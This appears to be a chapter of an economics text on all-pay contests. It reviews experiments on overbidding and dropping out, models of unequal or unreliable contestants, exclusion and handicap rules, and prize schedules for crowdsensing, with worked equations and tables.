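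In *Strategic behavior and learning in all-pay auctions*, Bachrach, Kash and colleagues (2019) ran an all-pay auction with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The distribution of bids had two peaks, one very low and one very high, and people tended to bid more than they would in equilibrium.

The peak at high bids is more surprising than the one near zero, because equilibrium predicts only the peak near zero in two standard cases. In the uniform example, larger contributions are less common than smaller ones, however many contestants there are. The same is true when three or more equally skilled contestants know each other's skill and randomize.

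Bachrach and colleagues also compared how workers adjusted their bids with established online learning algorithms, which shift over many rounds toward bids that have done well. The workers learned poorly by this standard. That is understandable, because people can learn only slowly from an all-pay auction. With six contestants and uniform skills, someone with a skill of 0.5 should win only one contest in 32. Large mistakes also have little effect on expected profit. In the earlier two-person example, a contestant who bids 0.32 when she should bid 0.18 gives up only 11 percent of her expected profit.

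Bachrach and colleagues suggest teaching participants about strategy in such contests. A sponsor running a single contest has little reason to do this, since people who understood the game would probably stop overbidding. A platform has more reason, because it needs contestants to come back, and people who keep losing money may not return.

### Private valuations in the laboratory

In *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, Noussair and Silver (2006) tested the basic model by having six contestants with independent private valuations bid for one prize. Total bids were significantly higher than in equilibrium, and higher than in a comparable auction where only the winner paid, although revenue equivalence predicts no difference. Hyndman, Ozbay and Sujarittanonta (2012) point out in *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* that only contestants with higher valuations tended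 to overbid. Bids moved closer to equilibrium over time, so a sponsor who benefits from overbidding at first may not keep benefiting in later contests.

In *A Comparison of Multiple-Unit All-Pay and Winner-Pay Auctions Under Incomplete Information*, Barut, Kovenock and Noussair (2002) auctioned several items at once, which corresponds to offering several equal prizes. Across 23 sessions, all-pay and winner-pay auctions raised about the same revenue, and both raised more than the equilibrium amount.

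In an earlier version of that paper, groups of six bid for either two or four items, with three all-pay sessions of each kind. The two-item auctions raised more revenue. In theory, both should raise the same amount when valuations are uniformly distributed, since two prizes raise 2 × 4/7 of the highest possible valuation and four raise 4 × 2/7. The four-item auctions also gave away twice as many prizes. A sponsor with a fixed budget would have to halve each prize to offer four instead of two, and would presumably raise even less.

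Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations*, tested the theory of how to divide prize money among several prizes. The theory predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability. In the experiment, the least able subjects did little or nothing and the most able worked harder than predicted. These deviations largely cancelled out, so average behavior was close to the prediction.

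Dropouts matter more to a sponsor when the cost of effort is convex than when it is linear. In a six-person winner-take-all contest with uniform skills and linear costs, the less skilled half supplies less than 1 percent of the expected total, so the sponsor would lose little if they all dropped out. With quadratic costs, that half supplies 6 percent under a single prize and 12.5 percent under the three prizes that Zhang's formula recommends. The theoretical case for several prizes under convex costs therefore relies on contributions from less skilled participants, who tended to give up in the laboratory.

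Some of the gap in effort between strong and weak contestants is rational. Andreoni and Brownback (2014) modeled grading on a curve as an all-pay auction and compared contests with two bidders and one prize to contests with 20 bidders and ten prizes. In the larger contests, low-skilled students put in less effort and high-skilled students put in more.

The basic model predicts that weak contestants contribute less in a large field than in a small one, and strong contestants more, even though half the contestants win in both cases. In a large field, the ability needed to win a prize is almost certain to be close to the median, so a weak contestant is unlikely to win by facing weak rivals. With uniformly distributed skills and prizes of the same size, a contestant with skill 0.25 should cut her contribution from 0.031 to 0.002 when the field is large, while one with skill 0.75 should raise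 hers from 0.281 to 0.493.

### Explaining the two groups

Ewert, Heidekrüger and Bichler (2022) write in *Approaching the Overbidding Puzzle in All-Pay Auctions* that contestants with low valuations usually underbid, while those with high valuations overbid. Random error alone cannot explain this pattern. The equilibrium bid of a contestant with a low valuation is close to zero, and bids cannot be negative, so mistakes should mostly raise her bid.

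Limited reasoning could also explain only the dropouts, not the overbidding. In the level-k model, a level-1 player responds to rivals who bid at random, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Rasooly (2021) found that the all-pay auction with uniform values is especially good for distinguishing this model from equilibrium. If a rival's bid is equally likely to be anything up to the highest possible valuation, each extra dollar bid raises the expected prize by less than a dollar. A level-1 player therefore bids nothing, and a level-2 player needs to bid only slightly more than nothing.

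Other explanations make different assumptions about what contestants care about. The table shows results for simple versions of three of them, with two contestants whose valuations are uniformly distributed between $0 and $100. Risk-averse contestants would accept a certain $28 in place of a 50% chance of $100. Loss-averse contestants feel the pain of losing a dollar twice as strongly as the pleasure of gaining one. Regretful contestants who lose also feel bad about missing the profit they could have made by matching the winning bid.

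| Contestants | Bid at $25 | Bid at $50 | Bid at $75 | Bid at $100 | Expected total | Expected best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $3.1 | $12.5 | $28.1 | $50.0 | $33.3 | $25.0 |
| Risk-averse | $2.8 | $11.1 | $27.6 | $69.1 | $35.0 | $27.1 |
| Loss-averse | $1.8 | $8.3 | $22.5 | $50.0 | $27.3 | $21.2 |
| Regretful | $5.8 | $21.3 | $44.5 | $73.6 | $52.8 | $39.0 |

Risk aversion makes weak contestants underbid and strong ones overbid. A weak contestant will probably lose, so she bids less to put less money at risk. A strong contestant bids more to make an already likely win safer. But the weak contestants in this example cut their bids by only about a tenth, which is far from dropping out.

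Simple loss aversion makes weak contestants cut back more but never makes anyone overbid. Mermer (2022), in *Over-workers and Drop-Outs in Competitions*, explains both cutting back and overbidding by assuming that contestants measure losses against what they expected. A strong contestant expects to win, so she works hard to avoid the disappointment of losing. A weak contestant expects little and may make no effort. These predictions match the two groups observed by Müller and Schotter, who also suggested loss aversion as the explanation.

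Regret raises contestants' bids. In experiments by Hyndman and colleagues, telling contestants the winning bid afterward led them to bid more and drop out less often. Publishing the winning entry after each contest might therefore be a cheap way for a platform to get more work. On Taskcn, however, showing a strong entry while the contest was still open lowered quality.

Ewert and colleagues compared risk aversion with regret by fitting both to data from earlier experiments with people. For each possible strength of risk aversion or regret, they computed approximate equilibrium bids and checked how closely people's bids matched. Risk aversion fitted better with two contestants and regret with four, but only marginally. They did not test loss aversion, which best explains the dropouts.

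### From cash bids to prizes for work

Risk aversion may work differently outside the laboratory. In an experiment, a high bid puts the contestant's own money at risk, but a logo designer spends effort. If that effort doesn't change how much she values money, risk aversion lowers the value of a $250 prize, and therefore contributions, by the same proportion for every designer. In that case, it can't explain why some designers drop out and others overwork. Risk aversion is still a reason to offer several prizes, because two $125 prizes are together worth more to risk-averse designers than one $250 prize. Archak and Sundararajan therefore recommended more prizes for such contestants.

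Loss aversion carries over more easily, since people can also feel wasted work as a loss. It makes a second prize more attractive, but only very strong loss aversion changes the usual advice. In the example with three contestants and linear costs, if losses count twice as much as gains, the expected total falls from 0.500 to 0.386 under winner-take-all and from 0.333 to 0.307 under TopCoder's two-to-one split. The expected best entry is 0.273 under winner-take-all and 0.192 under the split. The split produces the larger total only when losses count more than about 4.4 times as much as gains.

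If the overbidding comes from inexperience, sponsors have no lasting reason to change the prizes, because contestants will move toward equilibrium as they learn. A sponsor who wants the best entry can tolerate most departures from equilibrium, since they tend to make strong contestants work harder. They can do more harm to a sponsor who wants a large total, especially one that needs small contributions from many people, such as a city mapping street noise.

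### What simulated bidders can show

Testing hundreds of ways to divide the prize money would be slow and expensive with human bidders, so Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) used simulated ones in *Designing all-pay auctions using deep learning and multi-agent simulation*. The bidders all valued the prize equally and knew that they did. They learned by fictitious play, in which each bidder repeatedly chooses the best response to how the others have bid so far. Gemp and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the sponsor's payoff for any set of prizes and used it to search for the best set.

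The sponsor in these simulations used only the best entry, got nothing from an entry below a minimum quality, and gained less from each further improvement in quality. In a three-bidder contest with one prize, the two losing bids together averaged 39.9 percent of the prize, compared with 40 percent in equilibrium. With four bidders, the best split gave 77 percent of the prize money to first place and 23 percent to second. The second prize helped because this sponsor cared more about avoiding a poor best entry than about getting an outstanding one.

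Gemp and colleagues also studied contests with luck, where nobody had worked out the equilibrium. The table shows the best prizes they found for ten bidders. Luck could raise or lower an entry's quality by up to the amount shown, given as a share of the total prize money.

| Largest effect of luck | First prize | Second prize | Third prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
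| 0.8% | 73% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 1% to 3% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 6% | 44% | 32% | 15% |

Even a little luck seems to justify a large second prize, but the last row is less reliable than the others. Gemp and colleagues estimated that, at that level of luck, a bidder could gain up to 9 percent of the purse by changing her strategy, compared with 0.2 percent without luck. They considered 9 percent fairly low, but each of the ten bidders receives only 10 percent of the purse on average, so the simulated bidders may still have been far from equilibrium.

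When Gemp and colleagues replaced fictitious play with reinforcement learning, in which bidders learn from their own rewards, bids stayed close to equilibrium only when first place received at least 80 percent of the prize money. They suggest that a cautious sponsor could consider only designs for which both methods predict the same behavior, which would mean a large first prize.

The main check on fictitious play was whether it matched equilibrium, so it is useful for solving a difficult model, but people in experiments repeatedly depart from equilibrium. A simulation would need loss aversion, or something like it, to produce participants who drop out and others who put in too much effort.

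Researchers have also begun using language models in place of human subjects. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) finds that auction formats rank in the same order with model bidders as with human ones. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which covers experiments in operations management, finds that models predict the effects of a change better than the spread of behavior. The spread matters to a contest sponsor because a two-peaked distribution can have the same average as a smooth one but a much better best entry. Neither result settles how language models would bid in an all-pay auction. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, found no published study comparing language models with people in that setting.

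### Human and artificial rivals

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, compared people with bidders trained on human behavior. Each of the 1,395 participants played 30 rounds of a live all-pay auction against the same opponent, for a prize of 100 points. Either player could raise the bid at any time, and the one who was behind could end the round by giving up.

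The winning bid averaged 50 points for the typical pair, but in 14 percent of pairs it averaged more than the prize was worth. A player who has already bid 95 against a rival's 100 does better by winning with 105 than by giving up, and the rival then faces the same choice. The payment rule may also have encouraged overbidding, because participants with a negative final balance lost only their bonus, so someone already well below zero had little reason to stop.

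Ferraz and Houf trained one artificial bidder to imitate people, using about 104,000 decisions by 206 human pairs. It didn't reproduce the way two people played together. In the first round, the median winning bid was about 75 points when a person faced an artificial bidder and 47 when two people faced each other, but by the fourth round the human pairs were bidding more. Some human pairs settled into taking turns winning with low bids. Both players finished with a profit in 15 percent of human pairs but only 5 percent of pairs with an artificial bidder. Few pairs in the training data had managed this, so the program had little chance to learn it.

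Participants also bid differently depending on how their opponent was described, regardless of who the opponent actually was. Telling them they might face a human raised the typical winning bid by 6.7 points, while telling them they might face an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8. Simply calling the opponent "an AI" had no detectable effect. The first two descriptions mainly changed how often participants raised their own bid when they were already ahead. Raising a leading bid increases what the leader has to pay, and under the standard equilibrium model she has no reason to do it more often against a rival described as human.

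## Contestants known to be unequal

On TopCoder, a programmer who registers for a contest can see when a rival is much better than she is. On other platforms, contestants may know only that some rivals are professionals and others are students. The basic formula assumes that every contestant's skill is drawn from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover either case.

### When both skills are known

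Suppose the prize is worth 1 and two contestants have known skills of 10 and 5. The stronger one could contribute up to 10 before the effort outweighed the prize, and the weaker one up to 5. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, credit the equilibrium of this contest to Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989). Both contestants randomize how much they contribute, as in any contest with known skills.

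The stronger contestant can guarantee herself a profit of almost 5 by contributing just over 5, which the weaker one will never match. The weaker one's expected profit is zero. The two cannot both contribute nothing with positive probability, because either could then win much more often by adding a tiny amount. So at least one of them sometimes makes a contribution so small that it almost never wins. A contestant who randomizes must expect the same profit from every contribution she makes, so this contestant's expected profit is zero. She must be the weaker one, because the stronger one can guarantee herself a positive profit.

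The highest contribution in equilibrium is 5. If it were lower, the weaker contestant could go slightly above it, win for certain and make a profit. At 5, the stronger contestant wins for certain and keeps 10 − 5 = 5, so she must also expect 5 from any smaller contribution she is willing to make. Let G₁(x) and G₂(x) be the probabilities that the stronger and the weaker contestant contribute no more than x. Then

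10·G₂(x) − x = 5 and 5·G₁(x) − x = 0,

which gives G₂(x) = (5 + x)/10 and G₁(x) = x/5.

The stronger contestant is therefore equally likely to contribute any amount between 0 and 5, and averages 2.5. The weaker one contributes nothing half the time and otherwise is equally likely to contribute any amount in the same range, so she averages 1.25. The expected total is 3.75, the expected best entry is 2.917, and the stronger contestant wins three times out of four.

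For skills v₁ and v₂, with v₁ larger, the expected total is v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁) and the expected best entry is v₂/2 + v₂²/(6v₁). Both fall as the stronger contestant's skill rises. Suppose the weaker contestant has skill 5 and the stronger contestant's skill rises from 10 to 20. The stronger contestant still contributes 2.5 on average, because her average contribution depends only on the weaker contestant's skill. But the weaker contestant stays out 75 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, and the expected total drops from 3.75 to 3.125.

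A third contestant with a skill of 4.5 would contribute nothing, because the other two compete hard enough to make any contribution unprofitable for her. Hillman and Riley used this result to explain why few groups lobby for political favors, and why they spend so little compared with what the favors are worth.

### Excluding the strongest contestant

A sponsor may therefore gain by excluding the strongest contestant. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) showed that a politician may collect more from lobbyists by excluding those who value the prize most.

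With skills of 10, 5 and 4.5, excluding the strongest contestant leaves two who are closely matched. The weaker one now stays out only 10 percent of the time. The expected total rises 14 percent, from 3.75 to 4.275, but the expected best entry rises only from 2.917 to 2.925. The contestant with skill 5 contributes 2.25 on average, less than the 2.5 that the strongest used to contribute. Most of the gain in the total comes from the second-best entry, which is of no use to a sponsor who wants a single logo.

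Exclusion also helps the sponsor only if the third contestant's skill is very close to the second's. It must be above 4.11 for exclusion to raise the total and above 4.49 for exclusion to raise the best entry. A sponsor who wants the best entry would have to measure skill very precisely to gain anything. The largest possible gain in this example is from 2.917 to 3.333, when the third contestant's skill is 5.

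In the laboratory, exclusion did not benefit the sponsor even where the theory predicted that it would. Fehr and Schmid, in *Exclusion in the All-Pay Auction*, found that the strongest bidders gave up a substantial part of their expected profit for a secure payoff. For example, if the contestant with skill 10 always contributed slightly more than 5, the sponsor would get more from her alone than from the other two together.

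Baye and colleagues showed that when several weaker contestants have the same skill, there is a continuum of equilibria with different expected totals, so theory does not give a single prediction. With skills of 10, 5 and 5, the expected total is 3.75 if one of the weaker contestants always stays out, but only 3.62 if both compete in the same way. The best entry also falls, from 2.92 to 2.72. Each weaker contestant contributes less because the other is competing, and the strongest can then contribute slightly less too.

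If all the contestants are equally skilled, the average total contribution is the same in every equilibrium, but the average best entry varies. Three contestants with a skill of 1 contribute an average total of 1. The best entry averages 0.6 if all three use the same strategy and 0.667 if one of them stays out.

### When only the distributions are known

A sponsor who invites a professional and a student may know roughly how good each is, but not how well either suits the task. Amann and Leininger (1996) solved this case for two contestants in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*. Contestant 1 draws her skill from a distribution F₁ and contestant 2 from F₂, with densities f₁ and f₂, and both distributions run from 0 to 1.

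Their method uses a function k that pairs the skills at which the two contestants contribute the same amount. If k(0.8) = 0.64, contestant 2 with a skill of 0.64 contributes as much as contestant 1 with a skill of 0.8.

Consider contestant 1 with skill v. A small increase in her contribution costs her that amount for certain, and it pays off only if her rival's contribution lies in the small gap she has just passed. In equilibrium the gain and the cost must balance, so the density of her rival's contributions at that point must be 1/v. By the same reasoning, the density of her own contributions there must be 1/k(v). As the contribution rises, the fraction of contestant 2's possible skills that it passes is therefore k(v)/v times the fraction of contestant 1's. Written as an equation, this is

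k′(v) = k(v)·f₁(v) / (v·f₂(k(v))).

The starting point is k(1) = 1, because both contestants must contribute the same amount at the highest skill level. If one contributed more, that contestant could cut back and still win for certain. The equation b₁′(v) = k(v)·f₁(v) then gives contestant 1's contribution, and the pairing gives contestant 2's. When the two distributions are the same, k(v) = v and the equation reduces to the basic formula for two contestants. Amann and Leininger prove that there is exactly one equilibrium.

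Some weak contestants may contribute nothing. In one example, the stronger contestant has skill below v with probability v⁵ and the weaker one with probability v². The weaker one then contributes nothing if her skill is below 3/8, which happens 14 percent of the time.

They also help explain what randomizing means when skills are known. As both skill distributions concentrate on a single value, the pattern of contributions approaches the randomized equilibrium, even though no contestant randomizes. Suppose each of two contestants has skill below v with probability v¹⁰, so a contestant's skill is above 0.9 about two thirds of the time. A contestant with skill 0.90 contributes 0.29, one with 0.95 contributes 0.52 and one with 0.99 contributes 0.81. Someone who could not see these small differences in skill would think the contestants were choosing at random.

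Exclusion mainly helped the total when skills were known, but with private information it can lower the total and raise the best entry. In this nearly equal field, adding a third contestant of the same kind raises the expected total from 0.866 to 0.922 but lowers the expected best entry from 0.587 to 0.560. *On the “Exclusion Principle” in all-pay auctions with incomplete information* reaches the same conclusion in its simplest model, where a sponsor who wants the largest total would not exclude anyone, while one who wants the best entry might.

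### Why the stronger contestant holds back

*Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* works through a case with a simple solution. The strong contestant's skill is uniform between 0 and 1, so F₁(v) = v. The weak contestant has zero skill with probability 1/2 and otherwise draws from the same uniform distribution, so F₂(v) = (v + 1)/2. The prize is 1, and contributing b at skill v costs b²/v.

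Here k′(v) = 2k(v)/v, so k(v) = v². If cost were linear, the strong contestant with skill v would contribute ∫₀ᵛ t² dt = v³/3. Because cost is quadratic, she contributes the square root of that, √(v³/3). The weak contestant with skill v contributes as much as a strong one with skill √v. The table compares these contributions with those in contests between two strong or two weak contestants.

| Skill | Strong, facing strong | Strong, facing weak | Weak, facing strong | Weak, facing weak |
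|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.177 | 0.072 | 0.204 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.204 | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.530 | 0.375 | 0.465 | 0.375 |
| 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.500 |

The strong contestant contributes less against a weak rival, whatever her own skill level. Because the prize is fixed, she gains nothing by winning by more than a small margin, and half the time her rival contributes nothing. The weak contestant can anticipate this, so when she has some skill, she works harder than she would against another weak contestant.

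The sponsor loses more from the first change than it gains from the second, because the strong contestant is more often highly skilled.

| Contestants | Expected total | Expected best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong | 0.707 | 0.471 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.396 | 0.308 |
| Two weak | 0.250 | 0.208 |

The mixed contest produces 17 percent less in total than the average of the other two, and its best entry is 9 percent worse than the average of their best entries. A platform with two professionals, two students and two tasks of equal value would therefore do better to put the professionals on one task and the students on the other than to pair each professional with a student. This assumes that the students' work is of some use, although the best entry on their task is only 0.208.

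The less skilled contestant wins the mixed contest one time in 12. For example, a weak contestant with skill 0.7 beats a strong one with skill 0.8. Revenue equivalence therefore fails. With linear cost, the mixed contest has an expected total of 0.150, while a second-price auction, which always picks the more skilled contestant, would raise 0.167.

Three or more unequal contestants need more than one pairing function. With three, contestant 1's chance of winning is the product of her two rivals' chances of contributing less than she does, so her best choice depends on how both of them behave, and their best choices depend on hers. All the pairings have to be solved together, starting from a highest contribution that nobody knows in advance, so the solution has no general formula. The approximation that *Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* cites works only for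 contestants who are almost equal.

### Two prizes among unequal contestants

If skills are known, a sponsor can calculate the effect of offering more than one prize, and the result differs from the earlier advice to offer a single prize.

Contests with several equal prizes are easier to analyze. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* credits Siegel's 2009 and 2010 papers with characterizing equilibrium strategies and profits in a broad class of such contests. By his payoff result, with linear cost and k equal prizes, each of the k most skilled contestants expects to earn what a prize is worth to her minus what it is worth to contestant k + 1, and everyone else expects to earn nothing. With one prize, this gives the profits of 5 and 0 in the first example.

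Suppose the sponsor splits the purse into two equal prizes for the contestants with skills of 10, 5 and 4.5. Measured in contributions, each prize is worth 5, 2.5 and 2.25 to them, so their expected profits are 2.75, 0.25 and 0. All three now compete. The strongest never contributes less than 1.125, because she would lose more than the others by finishing last.

*The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* explains why contests with prizes of different sizes are harder to analyze. With a single prize, the contestant who values it most wins most often and earns the most. With two different prizes, each contestant has to weigh her chance of winning each one, and the ranking of contestants may be unclear if one mainly wants first prize and another would be happy with second. Xiao developed an algorithm that constructs the equilibrium when unequal contestants compete for several different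 prizes.

For three contestants and TopCoder's two-to-one split, the equilibrium can be found by hand. A contestant earns a third of the purse for each rival she beats, so her expected prize is a third of the purse times the sum of her chances of beating each rival. For the contestant with skill 10 to be indifferent between nearby contributions, the densities of her two rivals' contributions must add up to 3/10. For the contestants with skills 5 and 4.5, the sums must be 3/5 and 3/4.5. Solving these three equations gives densities of 0.483, 0.183 and 0.117 for the strongest, middle and weakest contestant.

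Adding up the strongest contestant's density from the maximum contribution downward gives 1 after a distance of 2.07, so she always contributes within 2.07 of the maximum. Below that range, only the other two compete, with densities of 0.667 and 0.6. The middle contestant's total probability reaches 1 after another 0.93, which must be where contributions reach zero. The maximum is therefore 2.07 + 0.93 = 3. The weakest contestant has a probability of 20 percent left over, which is her chance of contributing nothing. The expected profits are 3.67 for the strongest contestant, 0.33 for the middle one and 0 for the weakest.

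| Rule for skills 10, 5 and 4.5 | Expected total | Expected best entry |
|---|---|---|
| One prize | 3.750 | 2.917 |
| One prize, strongest excluded | 4.275 | 2.925 |
| Two thirds and one third | 3.734 | 2.164 |
| Half each to the top two | 4.191 | 2.028 |

Under linear cost, two equal prizes raise the total by 12 percent, whereas a second prize always lowered it when skills were private draws from the same distribution. The total rises here because the strongest contestant faces little competition for a single prize, while the other two are closely matched and compete harder to avoid last place when there are two. However, the best entry is 30 percent worse with two prizes, so a sponsor who needs one good logo should still offer one prize.

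### Head starts and handicaps

Excluding the strongest contestant is a crude way to make a contest closer. The sponsor could instead let her compete but make it harder for her to win.

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, propose that the strongest contestant should win only if she beats every rival by a set margin, which must be smaller than the difference between the two highest skills. With skills of 10 and 5, the stronger contestant adds the margin to whatever she would have contributed and the weaker one behaves as before, so each wins as often as before. The margin transfers the stronger contestant's profit to the sponsor, who gets a total of almost 8.75 by setting it just below 5.

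The sponsor can also handicap the stronger contestant by multiplying her contribution by one half. The two then compete as equals, and each wins half the time. The stronger contestant contributes 5 on average and the weaker one 2.5. The table compares these rules with a minimum standard just below 10, which only the stronger contestant can reach.

| Rule for skills 10 and 5 | Expected total | Expected best entry | Chance that the stronger contestant wins |
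|---|---|---|---|
| Highest contribution wins | 3.75 | 2.92 | 75% |
| Stronger contestant's work counts half | 7.50 | 5.42 | 50% |
| Stronger contestant must win by almost 5 | 8.75 | 7.50 | 75% |
| Minimum standard just below 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 100% |

Under either handicap, the sponsor sometimes has to pay someone whose entry was not the best. This is an advantage in the political setting Gale and Stegeman had in mind, because a prize that always goes to the same generous lobbyist looks like a bribe. A bakery doesn't have that concern, and if it knows exactly how good each designer is, the minimum standard works better than any handicap. Setting that standard amounts to hiring the better designer to do a specified job.

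The handicap does have an advantage if the sponsor overestimates the stronger contestant's skill. Suppose the sponsor believes this skill is 10, but both contestants know it is 9. A minimum standard just below 10 then produces no contributions. A required margin of 5 still produces a total of about 6.5, because the stronger contestant stays in the contest 80 percent of the time. If the highest contribution wins, the total is 3.9.

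When the margin rule is available, excluding the strongest contestant never raises the total, but excluding the middle one can. With skills of 10, 5 and 4.5, inviting only the strongest and the weakest and raising the margin to almost 5.5 increases the total from 8.75 to 8.76.

These remedies all help the weaker contestant, which can be a mistake when skills are private. In the earlier mixed contest, the weak contestant already wins too often, since she sometimes beats a more skilled rival. Suppose cost is linear and the sponsor counts the strong contestant's work double. The strong contestant then contributes v²/4 and the weak one v²/2, and the more skilled contestant always wins. The expected total rises from 0.150 to 0.167 and the expected best entry from 0.125 to 0.140. The handicap makes the weak contestant, who is often useless but sometimes excellent, work harder when she is excellent.

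Bias can help even when the contestants are identical. Chawla and colleagues give an example with two contestants, each of whom has a skill below x with probability x^1.5. The best rule that treats them alike pays the better entry if that entry reaches a minimum standard of 0.315, and produces an expected best entry of 0.396. A biased rule keeps this standard but gives contestant 1 the prize if she contributes at least 0.681, whatever contestant 2 does. If contestant 1 contributes between 0.418 and 0.681, her entry counts as only 0.418, and contestant 2 wins ties.

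The promise leads contestant 1 to contribute much more at some skill levels. With a skill just above 0.75, she contributes 0.681 to be certain of winning, compared with about 0.42 under equal treatment. Contestant 2 cannot beat her when she does this, so contestant 2 never contributes more than 0.418, however skilled. The expected best entry rises to 0.397, while the expected total falls by about 2 percent. The gain is too small to justify the unfairness, and Chawla and colleagues note that favoring one of two equals may be socially unacceptable.

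Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, find that when two players compete in several Tullock contests at once, giving the weaker player a head start can maximize total effort, although the best head start is sometimes zero. A sponsor can also set a separate prize schedule for each contestant, so that a strong contestant gains by winning with a better entry.

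### Contestants who may not take part

Contestants can also differ in how likely they are to take part. Someone who registers may fall ill or get paid work elsewhere. *Agent Failures in All-Pay Auctions* (Lewenberg, Lev and colleagues, 2017) studies contestants who all have a skill of 1. They know each other's chances of taking part, but not who will actually take part.

When everyone is certain to take part, equally skilled contestants with known skills expect no profit. If some may be absent, a contestant can win with almost no work when nobody else turns up. Each participant therefore expects a profit equal to the chance that all contestants except the most reliable one are absent.

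In one example, four contestants take part with probabilities of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/3. The chance that the last three are all absent is 1/4 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/12, so each contestant who takes part expects a profit of 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Chance of taking part | Average contribution when taking part |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.207 |
| 75% | 0.277 |
| 50% | 0.394 |
| 33% | 0.518 |

The least reliable contestant contributes the most when she takes part, because she always has at least one rival. The most reliable contestant sometimes has none, so she can contribute less.

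The expected total is 0.785, compared with 1 if all four were certain to take part, and the expected best entry is 0.490 instead of 0.571. More reliable contestants do not always benefit both kinds of sponsor. A sponsor who wants the largest total always gains from an additional contestant, however unreliable, but one who wants the best entry does best with exactly two contestants, both certain to take part, which gives an expected best entry of 0.667.

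When all contestants are equally likely to take part, the expected total is the probability that at least two of them do. Ten people who each take part with probability 20 percent produce an expected total of 0.624 and an expected best entry of 0.399. Two people who are certain to take part produce an expected total of 1 and an expected best entry of 0.667, although the average number of participants is the same. A sponsor should therefore prefer two committed contestants to a long list of casual registrants, at least when everyone is equally skilled.

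Lewenberg and colleagues state that the best entry always improves as the number of equally reliable contestants grows, but their formula contradicts this when contestants are very reliable. If each contestant has a 90 percent chance of taking part, the expected best entry is 0.567 with two contestants, 0.590 with three and 0.570 with four. The third contestant helps because one of the others may be absent, but further competition mainly discourages effort.

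Contestants in this model gain by seeming unlikely to take part, because their rivals then make less effort. TopCoder's best programmers instead signaled that they would take part, by registering early. But their rivals could enter another contest, which the model doesn't allow. The model also assumes that absences are unrelated to the competition, as when a server fails or the weather is bad, whereas some registrants on Taskcn probably gave up because of their rivals.

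## Crowdsensing with a prize that depends on the winner's contribution

In 2010 a research system called Ear-Phone used the microphones in people's phones to map street noise. Kanhere and Luo (2016), in *Mobile Crowdsourcing*, describe similar projects for air pollution, road traffic and fuel prices. This way of collecting data, known as crowdsensing or participatory sensing, uses up people's time, battery power and mobile data, and Kanhere and Luo warn that participation is often very low.

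*Profit-Maximizing Incentive for Participatory Sensing* (Luo, 2014) proposes paying for such data with an all-pay contest whose prize depends on how much the winner contributed. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* (Luo, 2016) extends the idea to crowdsourcing in general. The sponsor announces this kind of rule, called a prize schedule, before anyone starts work.

Like the city mapping street noise, a crowdsensing sponsor usually wants to maximize total contributions, because it can use the losers' data too. A contribution might be the number of hours someone records, adjusted for quality. But adding up contributions ignores overlap, such as when two phones on the same bus record much the same noise.

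A sponsor with a fixed purse can ignore the cost of the prize because that cost never changes. When the prize depends on the winner's contribution, the sponsor must weigh the extra data that a more generous schedule would bring in against its cost. Luo's sponsor therefore maximizes profit, defined as the sum of all contributions minus λ times the prize paid, where λ is the number of units of contribution the sponsor would give up to save one unit of money.

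### Working first or naming a price first

The usual alternative is a reverse auction, in which people state the payment they want and the sponsor hires those who ask for the least. In *Sustainable Incentives for Mobile Crowdsensing*, Luo, Kanhere and colleagues (2017) give three reasons to prefer an all-pay contest. People can start recording at once, without working out what to charge for a task that may take a minute. Nobody can win the job and then fail to do it, because the sponsor pays only for data it already has. The sponsor also needs no rules to make people state their costs honestly, because it never asks about costs.

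The last advantage is limited because people can fake their contributions. Luo and colleagues argue that nobody can lie about contributions because the sponsor can observe them directly, but Kanhere and Luo warn in their tutorial that malicious users may submit false data. For example, someone could leave a phone in a drawer and submit ten hours of silence. A contest that rewards quantity gives people a reason to fake readings, even though it gives them no reason to misstate their costs.

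An all-pay contest also pays the losers nothing. Another survey, *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing* (2015), lists a non-negative expected profit for every participant as a basic requirement. The all-pay contest meets this requirement only on average, and Luo and colleagues concede that the contest therefore gives people a weaker sense of security than an auction in which only those sure of payment do any work.

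Leaving losers unrewarded matters more in crowdsensing than in a logo contest, because a city needs noise readings week after week and people who keep losing may quit. Luo and colleagues suggest letting losers carry their unrewarded contributions into the next round. They also recommend offering several prizes, mainly so that people don't go unrewarded for long.

### Deriving the prize schedule

Suppose all n contestants draw their skills from the same distribution F, and a contribution of b costs a contestant with skill v an amount b²/v. Doubling a contribution then takes four times the effort. Let Z(b) be the prize for a winner who contributed b. A contestant with skill v wins with probability F(v)ⁿ⁻¹, so her expected payment is

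T(v) = Z(b(v))·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹,

and her expected profit is U(v) = T(v) − b(v)²/v.

The next step is to find how fast this profit rises with skill. A slightly more skilled contestant could make the same contribution, with the same chance of the same prize, and save b²/v² in effort for each extra unit of skill. She might also adjust her contribution, but a small adjustment makes almost no difference to her profit because she was already at her best choice. Therefore

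U′(v) = b(v)²/v².

This is the envelope condition. A contestant with no skill earns nothing, so adding up the gains from zero gives

T(v) = b(v)²/v + ∫₀ᵛ b(t)²/t² dt.

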